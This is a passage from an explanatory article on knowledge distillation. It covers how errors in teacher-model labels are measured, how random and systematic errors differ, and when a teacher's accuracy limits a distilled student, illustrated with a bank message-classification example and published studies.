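# Errors in AI-generated training labels and the limits they set on distilled models

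## What is a distilled model, and what counts as an error in its training labels?

A distilled model is an AI model that learned all or part of its task from the outputs of another model. This training is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them, usually a smaller one, is the student. Developers distil models because large models are slow and expensive to run, and because it is also expensive to hire people who can write thousands of good training examples. But the teacher's outputs contain mistakes, and the student trains on any that nobody catches.

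Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a large one assigned to images of handwritten digits. This reduced the small network's test errors from 146 to 74, compared with 67 for the large one. Kim and Rush (2016) applied the idea to machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, training the student on whole translations that the teacher had written. Chatbots followed in March 2023, when Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, paid less than $500 for 52,000 example instructions and answers from one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and trained a much smaller model on them. A month later, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) described the first attempt to have GPT-4 write such data in *Instruction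 Tuning with GPT-4*. In 2026 the practice is routine, though it is hard to measure how common it is. *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists Google's Gemma 3 models and Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models as distilled from larger models, and Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, describe its use in computer vision, language processing and scientific modelling.

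### An example: 10,000 customer messages

Suppose a bank wants a small model that sorts customer messages into categories such as "lost card", "pending transfer" and "close account". It has 10,000 old messages without labels, so it sends them to a strong model, the teacher, which labels each one with a category. The bank then takes a small model that has already learned general English from a large body of text and trains it further on the 10,000 labelled messages. Training a model further on a narrower set of examples is called fine-tuning.

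Later an expert on the bank's staff reads the messages and disagrees with the teacher on 1,000 of them. The expert's labels serve as ground truth, meaning the correct answers or the best available substitute for them. The label error rate is the share of the teacher's labels that differ from ground truth, which is 10% here.

Real projects look much like this. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that Meta built to flag unsafe text, to sort about 97,000 prompts into seven categories of harm, and trained a range of small students on the result. It then scored every student on 6,361 test examples whose labels came from another source. This matters because if the bank tested its student against the teacher's own labels, a student that copied all the teacher's answers,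 mistakes included, would score 100%, and a student that correctly labelled a message the teacher got wrong would lose a mark. Such a test measures student-teacher agreement (the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong) rather than accuracy.

### Errors in categories, solutions and scores

The bank's teacher supplies hard labels: one category per message, with no sign of doubt. An error is simply the wrong category.

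A teacher can also supply soft labels, its probabilities over all the categories. Fang and colleagues give the example of a picture that a teacher rates 0.72 cat, 0.20 fox, 0.06 dog and 0.02 rabbit. The hard label would be "cat". The soft label adds that the animal looks more like a fox than like a rabbit, and the student can learn from that too. The probabilities come from raw scores, one score zₖ for each category k, through the formula

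pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the probabilities spread. A higher temperature lifts the small ones, so that the student has more to learn from them. In the classic recipe the student minimises a sum of two penalties, one for missing the known correct label and one for departing from the teacher's probabilities, with a weight λ on the second. The bank has no known correct labels, so only the penalty for departing from the teacher remains.

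The error rate describes soft labels less precisely than hard labels. For example, a teacher might rate a message about a pending transfer 0.55 "failed transfer" and 0.40 "pending transfer". Its top answer is wrong, but the label still gives the correct answer substantial probability. A label can also have the right top answer but badly inaccurate probabilities. Fang and colleagues argue that a slightly less accurate teacher can be better to learn from if its probabilities are more reliable.

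For mathematics, programming or medical questions, the teacher usually writes a full worked solution, and the student trains on every line of it. Often the only ground truth is a final answer from an answer key, so a solution counts as wrong only if its final answer is wrong. Solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning therefore pass. For example, a model can simplify 16/64 by crossing out both 6s and get 1/4, which is correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions from a small model into six types. In one type, the model tests a rule on a few cases and declares it general. In another, it computes x = −5 when the true value is 5, but its final answer is still right because the question asked only for the absolute value. The "miracle steps" of the title are jumps from a confused derivation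 straight to the correct result, which the researchers link partly to memorised answers. They also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions, chosen because the small model had only ever solved them by flawed reasoning. The rate of such false successes ranged from 14% for GPT-5 to 48% for o4-mini. These figures are far too high to serve as general rates because of how the questions were chosen, but strong models clearly had the problem too.

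Whether a lucky solution is an error depends on what the student is supposed to learn. A label error rate computed from an answer key counts it as correct, but it can still be harmful as training material. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares students of teachers that did and did not see the answer before writing their solutions. The student scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when its teacher had seen the answer. Most of the drop came from solutions that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it, which a check on the final answer cannot catch. In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that factual errors in the steps where a model proposes possible diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8% after distillation. A model can make a false statement when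 ruling out a disease and still choose the right option, for instance because that disease was a wrong option anyway.

The teacher may also score the student's own answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. If it marks each answer right or wrong, it can err by accepting a bad answer (false acceptance) or rejecting a good one (false rejection). Each type of error needs its own rate, because a single combined rate can hide a large difference between them. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge whether answers matched a reference. Under one of the prompts, the smallest model accepted 79% of the wrong answers but rejected only about 12% of the right ones. A student trained on that model's verdicts would have most of its wrong answers marked right.

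In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of giving one verdict on the whole answer. In a common version, the score measures how much more probable the token is under the teacher than under the student. Errors are harder to define here because ground truth usually applies to finished answers, not single tokens. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list of eight items after the seventh in about a fifth of their outputs. This places the error at one identifiable point, where the teacher gives too much probability to the token that closes the list.

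All of this assumes that each message has a single right label, but some have two. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) gives the example of a bank customer who asks to close a savings account and move the remaining balance to a checking account. "Close account" and "transfer funds" both fit. If the bank's expert chose one and the teacher the other, the message is counted among the 1,000 errors although the teacher did nothing wrong. Such messages are not unusual. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced BANKING77, a collection of 13,083 bank queries in 77 categories, some of which partly overlap. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two sources of disagreement among human labellers: they may hold different views of what the correct label is, or hold the same view and record it unreliably. Only the second is error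 in the ordinary sense. The bank could let a message carry several labels, as Cruz Filho and colleagues do with their harm categories. If it allows only one, some of its 10% is a difference of opinion that a better teacher would not remove.

### Random and systematic error

Two teachers can each mislabel 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 messages and leave it with very different data.

Teacher A has a 90% chance of labeling each message correctly and otherwise picks a wrong category at random. If the bank asks five times about each message and keeps the most frequent answer, fewer than 100 labels should stay wrong. Teacher B gives the same answer every time. It labels 9,000 messages correctly but files all 1,000 messages about a pending transfer under "failed transfer", and those labels stay wrong however many times the bank asks.

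Teacher A's errors are random, meaning that it makes them only some of the time on a given input, so repeated sampling would usually give the right answer. Teacher B's errors are systematic, meaning that it makes them most of the time on a given input or kind of input, and repeated sampling does not remove them. Majority-answer accuracy, the share of inputs on which the teacher's most frequent answer is correct, is 100% for Teacher A, given enough samples, and 90% for Teacher B. Teacher A labels about 900 of the 1,000 pending-transfer messages correctly and scatters the rest over other categories, while Teacher B labels all 1,000 incorrectly. Theory treats the two cases so differently because of this difference in the student's training labels.

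Real models can be much closer to Teacher B than one might expect from systems that generate text by sampling. Zhang and Martinez asked each of their seven models for ten verdicts on every item and measured ρ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item. N repeated verdicts are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. On the more balanced of their two test sets, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on one grading task, and stronger teachers may behave differently. Switching to another model may not correct the errors either. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) finds that language models agreed more with one another than with human labels, which suggests that they share some of their errors.

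Papers define "random" and "systematic" errors differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls an error systematic if it pushes labels across items in a consistent direction, for example against one dialect. Under that definition, a teacher that always misreads one oddly worded message makes a random error, but the test of repeated sampling would class the same error as systematic because the teacher repeats it each time. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses "systematic" only for errors that come from ambiguity in the task itself. Figures from different papers therefore may not be directly comparable.

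### The simple ceiling claim

The simple ceiling claim is that a student of a 90%-accurate teacher cannot exceed 90%.

The claim seems obvious because training pushes the bank's student only towards the teacher's labels. A student that matched them perfectly would reproduce all 10,000, including the 1,000 wrong ones, and would go wrong on new messages wherever the teacher would. A less than perfect student would seem only to add its own mistakes. Nothing in the data marks which labels are wrong, so it is hard to see how the student could become more accurate than the teacher. Still, not all researchers have taken the claim for granted. *Scientific Reasoning* (2025) leaves open whether students of a teacher at 80% of human performance would reach 80% of what human-written solutions make possible, or whether an ability to learn from noisy data would reduce the loss.

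The argument assumes that the student is wrong wherever it disagrees with the teacher. Suppose the teacher classifies 90% of new messages correctly and the student agrees with it on 95% of them. The student's accuracy could then be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It is 85% if every disagreement falls on a message the teacher got right, and 95% if every disagreement falls on a message the teacher got wrong and the student got right.

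### Other reasons a student falls short

Suppose instead that the bank's student reaches only 82%. The wrong labels could be the cause, but a student can also fall short of its teacher when every label is correct.

A distilled model may perform poorly because it is too small. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, both fine-tuned on the same 939,000 examples. The large model averaged 66.4 over five benchmarks and the small one 51.6. Since their labels were identical, label errors alone cannot explain the gap, which must come from size and from what the larger model had learned beforehand. Distilling the large model into the small one did not narrow the gap.

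Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, trained students of three sizes on the answers of one 32-billion-parameter teacher. From smallest to largest, the students retained 71%, 79% and 85% of the teacher's benchmark quality. The largest student retained 99% when it trained on the datasets' original answers instead, which suggests that the teacher's answers contributed to the loss, though not necessarily because they contained errors.

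The student may also have seen too few examples. The bank messages in *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* include 243 requests to check a balance but only three questions about credit scores, which is very little to learn a category from even if all three are labeled correctly. Liu and colleagues found that distillation helped most when data were scarce. It gained up to five points over ordinary fine-tuning at 10,000 examples, and the advantage shrank as the training set grew.

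Finally, the test inputs may differ from the training inputs. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set, then tested it on all ten digits. It misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes. Most of those errors came from a general bias against answering "3". When the researchers corrected for that bias, using the test set to choose the size of the correction, 14 errors on threes remained. A student trained only on 7s and 8s got 47.3% of the test images wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction. The bank would have the same problem when it launched a new product and customers began to write about it.

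Student models that write long answers are trained on text that the teacher model wrote. In use, they continue from what they have written so far, including any mistakes, so an early mistake affects everything that follows.

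## How often are AI-generated labels wrong, and how is the error rate measured?

The bank in the example knew its label error rate because an expert read all 10,000 messages. Most projects cannot afford that, and usually chose an AI teacher to avoid it, so they estimate the rate from a sample. Published estimates range from about 2% to more than 30%, depending on the task, the model and the people who supplied the correct answers.

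### Auditing a sample

To audit the labels, the bank first draws a random sample of, say, 100 of the 10,000 messages. If it picked messages that looked difficult, it would learn the error rate for difficult messages only. The expert then labels the 100 messages without seeing the teacher's labels, because a plausible wrong label can sway someone who reads it first. The bank then compares the two sets of labels and counts the matches.

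Suppose that 87 match. The teacher's estimated accuracy is 87%, but a different 100 messages would probably have given a different number. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the share of matches (0.87), n is the sample size (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is roughly 79% to 92%. The label error rate could be 10% or it could be 20%, and this audit cannot tell the bank which. To pin down a rate near 10% to within two percentage points either way, the expert would have to label nearly 900 messages.

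*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) describes an audit in which one person labelled 100 randomly drawn chatbot responses without seeing the automated safety labels. The person agreed with 93 of the automated labels, which gives an interval of about 86% to 97% for the agreement rate. The same person labelled 25 responses from a part of the data with harder distinctions and agreed with 15 of the automated labels. The researchers reported the two results separately because combining them would have made the labels look worse overall than they were. The labelling model had reported high confidence for every response in the audit, so its confidence would not have helped find the errors.

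Larger audits give narrower intervals. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), trained annotators and GPT-5.4 mini marked the same 3,864 items and agreed on 95.4% of them, plus or minus 0.66 points. That margin is calculated as if the items were independent, but they came from only 216 sessions, and the real uncertainty is larger if errors cluster within sessions.

A random sample also contains few examples of rare categories. A category that makes up 2% of the bank's messages would contribute about two messages to a sample of 100, far too few to estimate its error rate. The bank can draw extra messages from that category if it reports the category's error rate separately or weights the results by each category's true share of messages.

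### Agreement and accuracy

An audit measures how often the teacher and the expert agree, which equals the teacher's accuracy only if the expert is always right. Experts often disagree with each other. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested eight models on 3,962 tweets that two trained research assistants had already coded. The assistants had disagreed on 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the question, before their differences were resolved. A measured error rate of 10% on such data falls within that range.

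The measured error rate can depend more on which human judgments the AI labels are compared with than on which model produced them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites an AI grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of AI graders matched an expert panel's scores better than a second human panel did. On diagnosis, the AI graders' scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the first panel's, compared with 0.40 for the second panel's, although the second panel scored only 30 cases.

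Two labellers also agree on some items by chance. Suppose the bank wants to know only whether a message reports fraud, and 5% of messages do. If the teacher and the expert each flagged 5% of the messages at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because both would answer "no fraud". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the teacher and expert agreed on 93% of the fraud labels, kappa would be only 0.26. With two equally common categories, the same 93% would give 0.86.

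Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people label texts for 14 political-science tasks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with more than two labellers. In four tasks where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, the labellers agreed more than 85% of the time, yet alpha was below 0.45.

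Kappa does not show who is right when the labellers differ, and it treats an expert's mistake exactly like a teacher's.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

To avoid paying an expert, the bank might ask a second AI model to check all 10,000 labels. The checker will make mistakes too, but the bank can correct for them if it knows how often they occur. Let θ be the true share of correct labels. The checker accepts some share of the correct labels (its true-positive rate, TPR) and some share of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate, FPR). The share of all labels that it accepts is then

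p = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI checkers, with the example of one that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If this checker accepted 84% of the bank's labels, the corrected accuracy would be (0.84 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 90%. Without the correction, the bank would underestimate its labels' accuracy. If only half the labels were correct, the checker would accept 60%, and the bank would overestimate their accuracy. This checker's two kinds of error cancel out when the true accuracy is 75%.

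To estimate the two rates, the bank still needs an expert to label a smaller set of messages that the checker has also judged. In one case Lee and colleagues work through, it takes about 200 such examples to bring the confidence interval below ten points, even when the number of labels to be checked is unlimited.

The correction is unreliable when the checker accepts wrong labels almost as often as correct ones. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)², where TPR is the share of correct labels the checker accepts and FPR is the share of wrong labels it accepts. For the smallest model that Zhang and Martinez tested, the accepted share would rise only from 79% to 88% if label accuracy rose from zero to 100%, so a one-point error in measuring the accepted share would shift the corrected accuracy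 by about 11 points.

### When the test labels come from AI

The same arithmetic applies to the student's final test if an AI model wrote the test labels. On a test with two possible answers, a student whose true accuracy is 95% appears to be 86% accurate if the labels are 90% accurate and the student's errors are independent of the label errors. The student matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005).

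If the student's teacher wrote the test labels, the student's errors are not independent of the errors in the labels. A perfect copy of a teacher that is 90% accurate would score 100% on this test, 14 points above a student that is actually 95% accurate.

The correction formula cannot fix this. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, it correctly turns the first student's 86% back into 95%, but it gives 112.5% for the copy. That result is impossible, so it is at least a sign that the errors were not independent. If a student had picked up only some of its teacher's errors, the formula could give a believable number that was just as misleading.

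A bank may also test against AI-generated labels without knowing it, if it buys them as human work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their work because they used AI to do it. One contractor said that people in a group of thousands did this "all the time", and another admitted having done it. Mercor, which supplied some of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it. An internal document told reviewers of the contractors' work not to use AI-detection software, which it described as unreliable, and to judge by the overall pattern instead. The report gives no estimate of how many labels were affected. But if the expert in the bank's audit had pasted the messages into a chatbot, the audit would have compared one model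 with another and counted any errors they shared as correct labels.

### Measured error rates

Many of the early figures are for GPT-4. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) used GPT-4 to label texts for 14 classification tasks from published social-science research, then trained small student models on some of the labels. They took the data from password-protected archives so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the human labels during its training. GPT-4's error rate, measured against 1,000 human labels per task, ranged from 2% to 19%, with a median of 12%.

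These averages hide large differences between classes. Precision is the share of the texts GPT-4 assigned to a category that really belonged there, and recall is the share of the texts belonging there that it found. Six of the 14 tasks show how far these can depart from accuracy:

| What GPT-4 had to identify | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to religious groups | 98% | 47% | 88% |
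| References to political groups | 88% | 30% | 79% |
| Speeches about immigration | 81% | 74% | 90% |
| Speeches with a neutral tone on immigration | 83% | 27% | 25% |
| Manifesto sentences about the future | 82% | 87% | 83% |
| One of two categories of fear and hate speech | 97% | 3% | 25% |

GPT-4 mislabelled only 2% of the texts in the religion task, but 53% of the texts it flagged as references to religion were wrong. A student model trained on these labels would see more false examples of the category than true ones. In the last task, positive examples were so rare that a model that never flagged anything would have had close to 100% accuracy.

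The median precision over the 14 tasks was 51% and the median recall was 80%, so GPT-4 tended to apply categories too freely. Pangakis and Wolken read its mistakes and found that they most often involved texts with language loosely connected to the category. At first, for instance, GPT-4 counted any speech that mentioned a foreign country as a speech about immigration. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) shows the same tendency over 27 tasks. The median accuracy was 85%, but either precision or recall was below 50% on nine tasks.

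Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on their 14 tasks. On the seven tasks where the three human coders agreed most, alpha between humans averaged 0.61, and alpha between model and human was 0.47 to 0.64 for every model except the oldest. On the other seven tasks, alpha between humans fell to 0.28, and for the same models alpha between model and human was 0.29 to 0.44. Much of the models' disagreement with the coders was on texts that the coders also disagreed about. In the first group of tasks, the models matched the third coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed on a text, but only 66% when the other two disagreed. The coders were the three researchers themselves, working from written instructions without practice or discussion, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard.

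Some of what looks like label error is therefore ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer instructions for one task, alpha among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well. But ambiguity cannot explain all of it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 37 tasks after removing texts on which human annotators disagreed. The study used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. Labels from the best models, of the GPT-4o generation, still led to the wrong statistical conclusion about 31% of the time. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues.

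The error rate also depends on how many items the teacher labels at a time. Pipal and colleagues found that six of their eight models lost less than two points of accuracy when they labelled 100 tweets at a time instead of one. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points at much larger batch sizes, partly because they returned answers that the software could not read. An audit of labels made one at a time would not have detected these losses.

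In two studies, automatic safety labels differed from human labels on between 14% and about 20% of items. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) describes a model trained on automatic labels of whether captions and images are harmful. The researchers checked 1,000 caption-image pairs against the majority vote of three people and found disagreement on 14% of captions and 19% of images. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compares toxicity labels from language models and crowd workers on news-site comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, called 22% of the comments toxic, while the crowd called 7.6% toxic. In a sample of about 60,000 comments, Haiku flagged 19% of those the crowd considered non-toxic and missed 35% of those the crowd considered toxic. Its labels differed from the crowd's on about a fifth of all comments. Labelling every comment non-toxic would have reduced the disagreement to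 less than 8%, but it would have missed every toxic comment.

In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* lists 13 studies in which AI graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Physicians also disagree with each other, so the upper limit is below 100%. In a small test of 50 items in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI graders matched physicians' judgements on 73% to 84% of items, while physicians scored about 87% on the same test.

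The errors often lean one way, either too lenient or too strict, and the direction varies by task. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 16 responses that the stricter of two clinicians had rejected, and rejected only one that this clinician had accepted. Three other leading models were also too lenient. In *MAM-AI* (2026), GPT-5 was too strict. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and GPT-5 marked nearly 19 percentage points fewer.

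### Testing whether errors are random or systematic

The most direct test is for the bank to have the teacher label each of the 100 audited messages ten more times and compare its most frequent answer with the expert's. This estimates majority-answer accuracy. The bank should repeat all 100 messages, not only the 13 that the teacher got wrong, because the teacher may have got some of the other 87 right by luck. The repeats must also use a temperature above zero, because at zero a model nearly always picks its most probable answer and every error looks systematic.

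Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text three times at a temperature of 0.7. About 85% of the texts received the same label every time, and accuracy on those was 19.4% higher than on the rest, as one would expect if some of the errors were random. But a stable label can easily be wrong too. When Yue had Haiku label the same comments again, only 2.4% of its labels changed. Since about 20% were wrong the first time, at least 88% of the errors must have recurred. Given the correlations that Zhang and Martinez measured on their more balanced test set, even an unlimited number of verdicts from one model would be worth at most two independent ones.

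The bank can also compare labels from different teacher models. If a second model labels a message differently, at least one of them is wrong or the message is ambiguous, so the message is worth the expert checking. In Nakamura and colleagues' data, the models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the human coders as on texts where the coders were unanimous. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they can make the same error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that language models and specialised decision models were wrong in the same places. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, counting a response as acceptable when at least two of four models accepted it gave a kappa of only 0.30 with the stricter clinician. All four models were too lenient, so combining their votes did not cancel out their errors. Requiring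 all four to accept raised kappa to 0.56, about the same as the best single model.

The bank can find shared and stable errors by breaking the audit down by class in a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each correct category, how often the teacher chose each possible label. Teacher A's wrong labels would be spread thinly over the whole table, while Teacher B's would all fall in the one cell that counts pending transfers labelled "failed transfer". Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, use such tables to find the problem categories and then read individual documents to decide whether the model, the written instructions or the human labels are at fault. In both projects they examined, the instructions were incomplete or contradictory, and correcting them reduced the errors on new documents. A systematic error can therefore be easy to remove once someone has found it. *Enhancing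 LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* proposes a small additional test with human labellers to estimate how much of the disagreement the task itself causes.

Error rates can also vary with features other than class and difficulty, such as wording. Yue sorted the non-toxic comments by how many times they contained "you" or a related word. Haiku flagged 12% of those with none and 51% of those with four or more, compared with 6% and 10% for a single crowd worker. The word itself caused part of Haiku's increase. Haiku labelled "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, but not the same sentence with "They're". Among clearly harmless replies that came deep in a conversation and addressed someone as "you", rewriting them this way reduced the share Haiku flagged from 28% to 20%. All seven language models in the study flagged comments containing "you" too often, so comparing the models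 with each other would not have exposed the error.

Neither kappa nor the standard correction protects against a pattern like this. Replies deeper in a conversation contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling by 0.12. Yue proves that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65. The standard correction assumes that the error rates are the same at every level, so it divides Haiku's slope by TPR − FPR, about 0.46 here, which more than doubles the false rise to 2.02 points. Yue instead used the labels to choose which comments were most worth sending to human raters, and used the raters' answers to correct the trend itself. In simulated audits, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise.

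## When is the teacher's accuracy a ceiling in theory?

If the bank's audit finds that 10% of the teacher's labels are wrong, a student trained on unlimited data could in theory reach 100% accuracy, stop at exactly 90%, or end up below 90%. The outcome depends on how the errors are distributed across the messages, and on whether the student gives its most probable answer or samples from its probabilities.

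### Random errors cost data but set no ceiling

Suppose the bank only wants to know whether a message reports fraud, and the teacher mislabels each message with the same probability e, independently each time. If the teacher labeled one message many times, about 1 − e of the labels would be right. If e is below 0.5, the right label is therefore the more frequent one, and a student that learns the more frequent label for each message will be correct. At e = 0.5, the labels contain no information about whether a message reports fraud.

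Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows how many labels this takes. It limits the chance that an average of independent observations strays far from its expected value. If each of k labels counts as 1 when right and 0 when wrong, then for any distance ξ

P(|observed share right − (1 − e)| ≥ ξ) ≤ 2 exp(−2kξ²)

The majority can be wrong only if the observed share falls from 1 − e to one half or less, a distance of at least (1 − 2e)/2. Substituting that distance for ξ gives

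P(majority wrong) ≤ 2 exp(−k(1 − 2e)²/2)

and to keep this risk below a chosen level δ, it is enough to have

k ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / (1 − 2e)²

The number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². Compared with a teacher that almost never errs, the bank needs 1.56 times as many labels at an error rate of 10%, 6.25 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. The formula overstates the absolute numbers. For e = 10% and δ = 1%, it gives 17 labels per message, when five are enough. But it gets the growth rate right. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022) show in *Knowledge Distillation* that even for a single input, no method can reliably identify the right label from fewer than a constant times 1/(1 − 2e)² labels.

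In practice the bank has one label per message, so the student must pool evidence from similar messages. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out why this works, following a 1988 proof by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird. A classifier with a true error rate of R disagrees with a noisy label if the classifier is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. Its rate of disagreement is

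(1 − e)R + e(1 − R) = e + (1 − 2e)R

This rises with R whenever e is below one half, so the classifier that fits the noisy labels best is also the one with the fewest true errors. At e = 10%, a perfect classifier disagrees with 10% of the labels, and one with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 14%. At e = 40% the figures are 40% and 41%, and the student needs far more messages to tell the two classifiers apart. If the student chooses among |H| possible classifiers, one of which is perfect, then

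m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

labelled messages are enough to bring its true error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The noise enters only through the same factor as before. However small the bank makes ε, some finite number of messages will do.

The disagreement formula can also estimate e without an expert. With enough data, the best classifier disagrees with a share e of the labels, so the student's disagreement with its training labels estimates their error rate. This works only if the errors are random and the student has not memorised individual labels. A student that had learned all of Teacher B's mistakes would agree with every label, so the estimated error rate would be zero.

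The bank could instead spend its budget on labelling each message several times and keeping the majority answer. According to *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), this takes slightly more labels in total than labelling new messages once each, so it makes sense mainly when the bank has run out of new messages.

With two categories, the error rate can vary between messages, and the right label is still the more frequent one for each message as long as the rate always stays below one half. With 77 categories, the right label only has to be more frequent than any other single label. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote among K independent answers returns the most probable one with probability at least 1 − (A − 1) exp(−Kγ²/2), where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the gap in probability between the two most probable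 answers. A teacher that labeled each message correctly only 30% of the time could therefore train a perfect student, provided that it gave no message the same wrong label more than, say, 10% of the time.

With a fixed amount of data, random errors in the teacher's labels reduce the student's accuracy. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves for linear regression that the student's expected error against ground truth grows with the variance of the teacher's noise.

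### Errors fixed by the input set an exact ceiling

The simple ceiling claim is exactly right for Teacher B, which labels every pending transfer "failed transfer". A student with unlimited data and the capacity to represent the teacher learns to copy it on every message, so the student's accuracy is also 90%. Another million messages would not help, because the teacher would give their pending transfers the same wrong label.

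A better training method could not avoid this using the labels alone. Teacher B's labels are identical to those a perfect teacher would give at a second bank where all these messages do concern failed transfers. Any method that departed from the labels at the first bank would also depart from them at the second, where they are correct.

Diochnos presents a theorem by Kearns and Li that uses the same idea. Suppose an adversary can replace a random 10% of the training examples with anything it likes. It picks a kind of message that makes up 11.1% of the original data and inserts copies with the wrong label. Right and wrong labels for this kind of message then each make up 10% of the data, and no method can tell which are which. So no method can guarantee an error rate below 11.1%, whereas random errors at the same rate set no limit.

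A teacher also repeats the same errors if it labels at a temperature of zero. It always picks the category it considers most probable, so a message for which the right category has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.6 always gets the wrong label. This removes the random variation before the student's training begins, and a student that copies the labels perfectly is only as accurate as they are.

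*LLMAAA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why its small students outperformed their teacher, ChatGPT, at finding names and relations in text, but part of that explanation is wrong. It considers a task with two labels, where the teacher is right with probability p > 0.5 on every input. A student flexible enough to fit any function learns to give the right label a probability of p, and because p is above 0.5, it chooses the right label every time. This is correct if the teacher's errors are random. *LLMAAA* claims that the conclusion also holds at a temperature of zero, because the errors still look random across inputs. But at that temperature each input has one fixed label, so such a flexible student would give the right label a probability of 1 on some inputs and 0 on others. The conclusion then holds only if the student cannot learn which inputs the teacher gets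 wrong. *LLMAAA* presents the argument as an intuition for a much simplified setting and leaves a rigorous analysis to later work.

### Teachers that make both types of error

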